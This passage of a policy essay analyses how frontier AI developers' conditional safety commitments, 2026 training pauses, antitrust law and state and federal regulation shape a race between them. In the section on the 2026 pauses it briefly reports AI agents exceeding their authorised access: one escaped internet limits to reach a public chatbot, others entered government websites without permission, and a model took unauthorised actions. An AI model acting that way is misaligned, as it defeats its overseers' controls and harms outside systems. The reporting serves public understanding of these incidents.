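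Anthropic softened the new policy within weeks, adding in April 2026 that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Neither change adds an obligation, but they make clear that the appendix isn't a complete list of reasons Anthropic might slow down.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support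 its claim that they are stronger.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can get the same instructions from another company's model, a strict filter at OpenAI hinders biologists without stopping him. The reasoning doesn't work for accidents, because a rival's escaped agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents less dangerous. If each of two developers has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 4 per cent. If one of them cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 3 per cent, even if the other changes nothing.

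The requirement to stay above the rival's safety level is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But the minimum it sets depends on the least careful company. In the example with safety levels of 8, 6 and 2, a company at 8 could fall to 3 and still meet the requirement.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. In the February 2025 version, the company describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and says that some protections do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. Its adoption of the framework's protocols may therefore depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A rival could read this as an invitation to join in, or as notice that Google DeepMind may drop a protection that others lack. The condition includes no minimum, no standard of evidence and no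 duty to announce a change, so rivals learn less from it about how Google DeepMind would respond than they learn about OpenAI from its clause.

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but that a pause by one company would mainly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

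*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, recalls that the blog had described Anthropic's June position as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is strong when a promise requires everyone to take part. Anthropic could answer it by promising a smaller delay in return for restraint by one or two named rivals. Even a short delay by OpenAI and Anthropic together would slow the two top-ranked companies.

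### When repeated competition supports cooperation

Alder and Birch met only once, but real developers compete again with every new model. If Alder goes fast while Birch is careful in one round, Birch can retaliate in the next. The prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even when the payoffs would lead both companies to go fast in a single round.

Suppose both companies start out careful, and each will permanently switch to going fast once it sees the other go fast. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. The weight is usually below 1 because companies prefer to earn money sooner and because there may be no next round.

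If both companies stay careful, each earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Now suppose Alder goes fast and Birch sees this only after k rounds. Alder earns 4 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every later round, which is worth (4 − 3w^k)/(1 − w). Staying careful is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4 − 3w^k, or w^k ≥ 1/3

The longer a breach stays hidden, the more the companies have to care about the future:

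| Rounds before the rival sees a breach (k) | Lowest weight at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a company values later income as much as present income, w is the chance that there will be another round. If Birch notices a breach after one round, cooperation can survive even when the race has a two-in-three chance of ending after each round. If Birch takes three rounds to notice, cooperation fails once the chance of the race ending after each round exceeds about 31 per cent.

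Rivals see a public release at once, but it's harder for them to tell when a company has dropped a test or trained a model in a badly secured environment. Embedded evaluators could bring this to light sooner if they were free to report what they saw. A shared measure of capability would also help. In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, to define thresholds that developers could cross only with adequate safeguards. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI published because they come from its internal code, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

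Going fast permanently after a breach is also harsh, because a single misunderstanding would end cooperation forever. Birch could instead go fast for one round and then forgive Alder. If Birch sees the breach after one round, Alder gains 1 and then loses 2 while both are fast, so the weight has to be at least one half to deter Alder. But if the breach stays hidden for three rounds, Alder gains 1 three times and loses 2 only once. One round of punishment is then too weak however much Alder cares about the future, so the punishment has to last longer when cheating is harder to see.

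When there are several developers, retaliating against one also harms others that did nothing wrong. If Alder speeds up to punish Birch, it also takes customers from careful companies, and in Gan's model it makes a catastrophe more likely for all of them. The threat is harder to believe because carrying it out would do so much harm.

### A race with a final winner

These results assume there is always a good chance of another round. If both companies know which round is the last, both go fast in it, because neither can punish the other afterward. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, neither has anything to lose by going fast in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that.

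A large final prize can break cooperation even when nobody knows when the race will end. Suppose Alder gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the round before, and its rival sees a breach after one round. By going fast, Alder gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 18 today, so Alder stays careful. If there is also a final prize worth 200 today, and one round's head start raises Alder's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points, the gain from going fast rises by 20 to 21. This exceeds the loss of 18, so Alder goes fast.

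Whether frontier AI has such a prize depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. If this process accelerated quickly enough, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent. Amodei wrote in November that AI models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement. In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Conditional promises are more likely to hold if the companies' managers expect many firms to succeed. But the managers' beliefs matter most when a lasting lead seems within reach, and a promise that had held for years could fail then.

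The old clause in OpenAI's Charter committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. This gave the leading project a reason to be careful, because a careful leader would gain OpenAI's help and have one less competitor. OpenAI would also lose less by coming second, if the winner shared the benefits. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and it would have had to keep the promise when it was most tempted to break it. Altman's 2026 principles dropped the clause, which was the only promise among these companies designed for the end of a race.

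### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026, which makes it possible to compare their conduct with these policies.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | A quarter of its production engineering projects also paused |
| Anthropic pauses some training and outside cyber tests in the summer | Two incidents with its own models | Several weeks | No public figure |
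| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models in September | Agents went beyond their authorised access | Still unclear on 1 December | "A real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | Past its planned October release | Lost or delayed sales |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Part of its lead |
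| Anthropic adopts a waiting period for new frontier models | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Probably small |

OpenAI's pause in the summer covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it intended to release. The company used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Brockman later said the company had also paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects to move engineers to security, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported.

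Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its post of 31 August that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

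In September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A few days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

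OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed failures of the companies' own safeguards. A company in that position also has to worry about investigators and customers, so it may want to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competitive pressure, but not that a developer would stop before something went wrong. Neither company gave a rival's restraint as its reason.

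Meta's delay is a weaker case. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had postponed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta's decision concerned only one launch, and outsiders can't tell how long the delay was without knowing the original launch date.

### Anthropic's steps in November

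Anthropic's delay in November is the best example of caution that no accident had prompted. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back full internal use of one.

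None of the situations described in Anthropic's policy clearly required the delay. The company had no clear lead over OpenAI, and there was no sign that it had strong evidence about the safety of every rival. So Anthropic did more than it had promised, which counts against critics who expect it to do only what its policy requires.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). However, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 security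 problems. Part of the benefit therefore comes from staff making the next model safer when they would otherwise have been speeding up its development.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by "more than a month". The blog accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in an investor document carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. METR's embedded team might be able to confirm the delay.

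The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's announcement. This might mean investors expected little harm from the delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier for research that makes future models more capable until two weeks after training it, though safety research can continue. Häggström calculates that this would add at most 84 days over six generations of models, and probably less, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research. If a new generation took 120 days, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, compared with up to 50 to 75 per cent for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. According to Häggström, Amodei won't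 adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman quickly matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators. A company can let evaluators in without delaying a model, so Altman's response is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a more demanding step.

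Altman also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage may have made it easier to pause training, because OpenAI could use the freed chips to serve customers. Later that month Altman wrote that developers needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting, and that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His position was therefore close to an unconditional promise.

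By 30 November OpenAI was putting more weight on reciprocity. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal a few hours after Amodei announced his delay, but they didn't offer a matching delay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

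Google seems to have moved faster. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind attributed the faster improvement and release of Gemini models partly to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint wasn't enough to make Google wait, but Google may have planned the releases long before its rivals slowed down, so it didn't necessarily take advantage of their pauses.

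This record is a poor test of reciprocity because nobody had made Google a specific offer. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down for their own reasons, and Google lost nothing by continuing. A specific offer would name a rival and state how long the delay would last, what the rival would have to do to extend it, and how each side could check on the other. Lawfare notes that a company that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. Such an offer could raise more concern because it would ask a competitor to agree.

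## Agreements between rivals and competition law

Rival AI companies that agree to slow down development may be breaking American competition law (usually called antitrust law), even if they only want to prevent an accident. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", because customers usually get better and cheaper products when companies compete. An agreement to delay AI models keeps new products from customers.

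Competition law is a large obstacle to the joint slowdown that Amodei wants. It hinders modest cooperation much less, since exchanging safety information usually carries little legal risk.

### How courts judge an agreement

Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal in themselves, or "per se". They don't consider the companies' reasons or ask whether the deal harmed anyone. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the damage to competition against benefits such as a better product that neither company could have made alone.

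An agreement to slow down AI could count as a restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a bare restriction of output. But the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes look at the effects of an arrangement when it is new to them.

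Safety can be a weak defence for an agreement between rivals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for work. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that rivals can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument. They might do better to argue that the agreement gives customers more reliable models.

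The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in the worst cases. The FTC, the states and private parties can also sue, and private parties who win normally receive three times their losses.

### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

The details of a real agreement could make it safer or riskier than the table suggests.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat reports | Low | Technical warnings reveal little about prices or plans |
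| Common test methods | Low | Each company still decides what to release |
| Joint safety research | Low to moderate | Researchers may learn a rival's product plans |
| A shared minimum standard for release | Moderate to high | Rivals jointly decide which products reach the market |
| An agreed limit on the rate of progress | High | Rivals directly restrict what they produce |

Sharing threat reports has the clearest precedent. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", as quoted by Brookings. Congress added an antitrust exemption for such sharing in 2015. A warning about a new way to get past a model's safeguards would be much like a report about a cyberattack.

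The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 can give some protection to common test methods and joint research. It requires courts to judge research ventures and bodies that write technical standards by their effects. Participants who notify the authorities are also liable only for actual damages, rather than three times that amount. Joint research is riskier when it involves unreleased models, because a company may learn what its rival is about to sell, and when. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been why they left out unreleased models.

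A minimum standard for release could shut out a small company that can't afford the tests. It could also become a maximum if AI developers that share it stop trying to exceed it. Carmakers have limited competition in a similar way. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

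In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stricter scheme in which developers stop work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities, and their rivals stop work on similar models. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells the other developers when to stop. Felstead argues in the longer paper that using an independent auditor with objective tests would make a court more likely to consider the agreement's effects. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

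An agreement to limit progress directly is the hardest kind to defend, and the 1993 act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. A law requiring the same limit would remove the antitrust problem, since companies that pause to comply with it aren't making an illegal agreement.

### What the companies already do together

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit the industry set up in 2023, is the main permanent channel between rivals. Of the five main American developers, only xAI isn't a member. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about risks. Few details of this sharing are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the members share their own embarrassing failures or mainly warn each other about attackers.

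In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't comment on the arrangement but said his staff monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The talks therefore began before Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. Lehane compared them to safety cooperation between airlines. The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. They can compare test methods fairly safely, but discussing release dates would be riskier.

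### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

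Three days later Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. He and Amodei were probably talking about different things. Lehane was asked about coordination on safety, much of which is already legal. Amodei also wants developers to consider joint limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Such limits are much closer to restrictions on output. By 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

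FTC chairman Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He thinks the companies are asking for barriers against new competitors, which he said "sure sounds like moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the requests a ruse.

Ferguson's objection applies more strongly to some agreements than others. If the leading companies write an expensive release standard that everyone has to meet, they gain protection from smaller rivals, whereas if they limit only their own progress, those rivals get a chance to catch up. But even this kind of limit could benefit the leaders and harm their customers. Suppose Alder and Birch would each spend $5bn on a new model that left their market shares unchanged. If they agreed to wait a year, both could put off the spending, and their customers would have to wait for better models.

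Other officials also doubt that the companies need an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department was also considering new guidance.

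Ferguson himself has supported guidance. In December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the guidelines that had explained since 2000 how the agencies judged cooperation between competitors. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about the dispute for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition.

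A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to sue over a plan. But the letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and the department can later change its position. Companies also have some reason to worry that officials who dislike an agreement's goals will investigate it. In 2019 the department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the investigation in February 2020.

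### The Banks-Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. The sponsors mostly presented the bill as a defence against China (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). They wanted American companies to warn each other about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Google was the only frontier developer they listed as a supporter.

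The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers agreements to delay or limit AI as well as information sharing, although the Bloomberg report described the bill as a narrow exemption for sharing information. These agreements may apply to training and development as well as release. The risks that justify them include weapons, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such dangers more likely. Amodei's proposed pacing could therefore qualify. The Law Reform Institute's earlier draft, from 2025, covered only information and assistance.

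Companies would have to meet several conditions:

- They must tell the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction before they begin. They don't need its approval, and the notice stays secret.
- Reducing the risk must be their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another aim.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they met this test and acted in good faith.
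- The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall risk, even if the companies' purpose was safety.

The second condition could be difficult to meet, because a pause that improves safety can also save each company a lot of money. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says that price-fixing, boycotts and agreements to divide the market would remain illegal. But the bill's clause ruling them out refers only to the exemption for sharing information. For agreements to delay AI, a court would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test.

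The bill hadn't become law at the start of December. An unnamed person told Bloomberg in September that it had been added to the annual defence bill, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate hadn't begun debating its version by early November. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

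### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask for a pause. Their reason was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

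Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signatories included Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Schulman's approach carries the most antitrust risk, because companies that agree on a limit by themselves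 have less protection than companies that follow a government order.

The letter is good evidence that people in the race are also worried about it. It is weaker evidence that they support any particular agreement, since someone who doubts that pacing would work could also sign the letter.

### Whether law or commercial interest is the larger obstacle

Employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't cooperate more, according to Just Security. The lawyers' caution can be reasonable even when a project is probably legal. Suppose joint research would be worth $100m to Alder, but its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit over $1bn in damage. Triple damages bring the expected loss to $150m, so the lawyers advise against the research. If the 1993 act limits the damages to $1bn, the expected loss falls to $50m and the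 research is worth the risk.

Felstead also thinks uncertainty deters useful cooperation, although he expects most safety projects would survive a legal challenge. But he found no sign that any frontier developer had asked the Justice Department for a review letter by 2025. He suggests that companies may fear an unclear answer that draws attention to them. They may also not want the cooperation enough to ask.

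A better test is what companies do when antitrust law isn't in the way. A developer can publish a report on its own accident without an agreement with anyone, yet other AI companies waited about a month for OpenAI's full account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still investigating and may have feared other kinds of lawsuit, but antitrust law doesn't explain the delay. By contrast, three rivals worked together against Chinese copying, which threatened their sales, despite facing the same legal uncertainty as on safety.

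These are only two cases, but they suggest that commercial interest is the larger obstacle to information sharing and joint research. An exemption would help test this. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Banks-Schiff bill, says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

Competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement between AI companies to limit progress. A careful lawyer would advise against such an agreement even if every company wanted it. With an exemption, each company could still gain commercially by breaking its promise, but the companies could then deal with that problem by contract.

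Suppose Alder and Birch agree that a company that goes fast must pay the other 2. Like the regulator's penalty of 2 in the earlier example, the payment makes it unprofitable to exploit a careful rival. It also compensates the careful company. If Birch goes fast, a careful Alder ends up with 2, but if Alder goes fast too, the payments cancel out and it gets only 1. Each company therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so Alder and Birch would need the exemption first. They would also need a way to prove a breach. Even then, a third developer that hadn't signed could go fast and take their customers.

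## Why companies ask for binding rules and also resist them

A contract between Alder and Birch can't stop a third developer from going fast, but a law can. Companies that say they value safety therefore have a reason to ask for regulation, and Altman, Amodei and Musk have all done so since 2023. Yet frontier developers have also fought many of the laws that legislators then proposed. The argument for a level playing field explains the requests:

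1. Safety costs a developer time and money.
2. A developer that pays this cost alone loses customers, or its lead, to rivals that don't.
3. A rule that binds every rival removes the disadvantage.
4. A developer that values safety should therefore want the rule.

In the example, a rule that makes both companies careful raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so both should vote for it. But Alder and Birch are identical and the rule treats them identically, which is not true of real developers and real laws.

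### When a rule leaves the field uneven

A company that expects to win the race gains less from a rule. Suppose Birch is far ahead of Alder. If both go fast, Birch expects a payoff of 4 and Alder expects 0. A rule that gives each company 3 is good for Alder and bad for Birch, even if their managers care equally about safety. So a company's opinion of a rule may depend as much on its place in the race as on its values.

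Rules also cost some companies more than others. When a law requires outside audits, a developer that already pays for them has no new expense, while its rivals have to start paying. Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a law costs every company $20m a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $40bn and 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $100m.

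A government can apply product rules to any company that sells in its market, but it can apply training rules only to companies that train models within its jurisdiction. The European Union can require a Chinese developer to test a model that it offers in France, but an American limit on the speed of research wouldn't bind a developer in Hangzhou. Amodei therefore wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

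A binding rule can also fail to constrain companies in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would make CAISI test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the agency missed a deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be.

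### Three state laws

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a federal agency to license the most capable models. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill and said Congress should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After winning several of these amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

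SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed. OpenAI asked him to treat a company as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Meta called it a positive step after it became law.

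New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after rewriting much of it to follow SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version and said they would prefer a federal law.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, with SB 53 and RAISE as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He says Anthropic helped pass all three. He says the company at first asked only for transparency because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have required pointless work while missing the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to make tests mandatory and let regulators block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can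 ground an aircraft.

Companies have found it easiest to support laws that require what they already do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks when SB 53 began to require them. Such laws could still affect their behaviour, because a state can now fine a developer that ignores its own framework. But a company's support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it would support a law that made it delay a model.

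### Europe's code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it obeys the law.

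OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google shared some of these concerns and also worried about trade secrets, but signed anyway.

In March 2025, before signing, Google urged the US government to discourage other governments from restricting American AI companies, and called the disclosure rules under discussion in Europe overbroad, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. The draft code published that month had already become more flexible, letting developers choose how to meet a security standard and requiring them to share less information. Industry groups still objected to outside risk assessments.

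| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked for other rules to count as compliance | Endorsed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed, then praise once signed |
| European code (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed with reservations | Refused |

A company may fight a rule and then accept it, as Google did when it signed the code. Once the AI Act was in force, Google had to comply with it anyway, and the code offered the simplest way to do so. The Act created a level playing field, but the legislature had to impose it against the wishes of some companies.

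### Federal preemption

Preemption is when a federal law removes the states' power to make their own rules on the same matter. Technology companies argue that they can't be expected to follow fifty different sets of rules. They have a point, since complying with each law takes separate reports and legal work, and a single national standard could be both stricter and cheaper to follow. But if Congress removes the state laws without replacing them, every developer is equally free to move fast.

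In March 2025, several companies told the Trump administration what they wanted, and Transformer summarised their answers. OpenAI wanted protection from state laws on frontier models, and from some liability, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws, with a national framework focused on security and standards that industry would help develop. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to require tests if there was evidence that models threatened national security.

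In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had campaigned publicly against the ban. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state laws. In March 2026 he asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", but he didn't want a new agency to regulate AI.

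In June 2026, Anthropic said in its Advanced AI Framework that Congress should preempt (override) state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the federal law should override state laws only on the matters it regulated, such as catastrophic-risk tests. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states would keep control of everything else, including child safety and consumer protection.

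A group of advocacy organisations went further in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September (ARI, 2026). They asked for a strong federal minimum that left the states free to do more, and for the government, rather than the companies, to write the standards.

### Lobbying and campaign money

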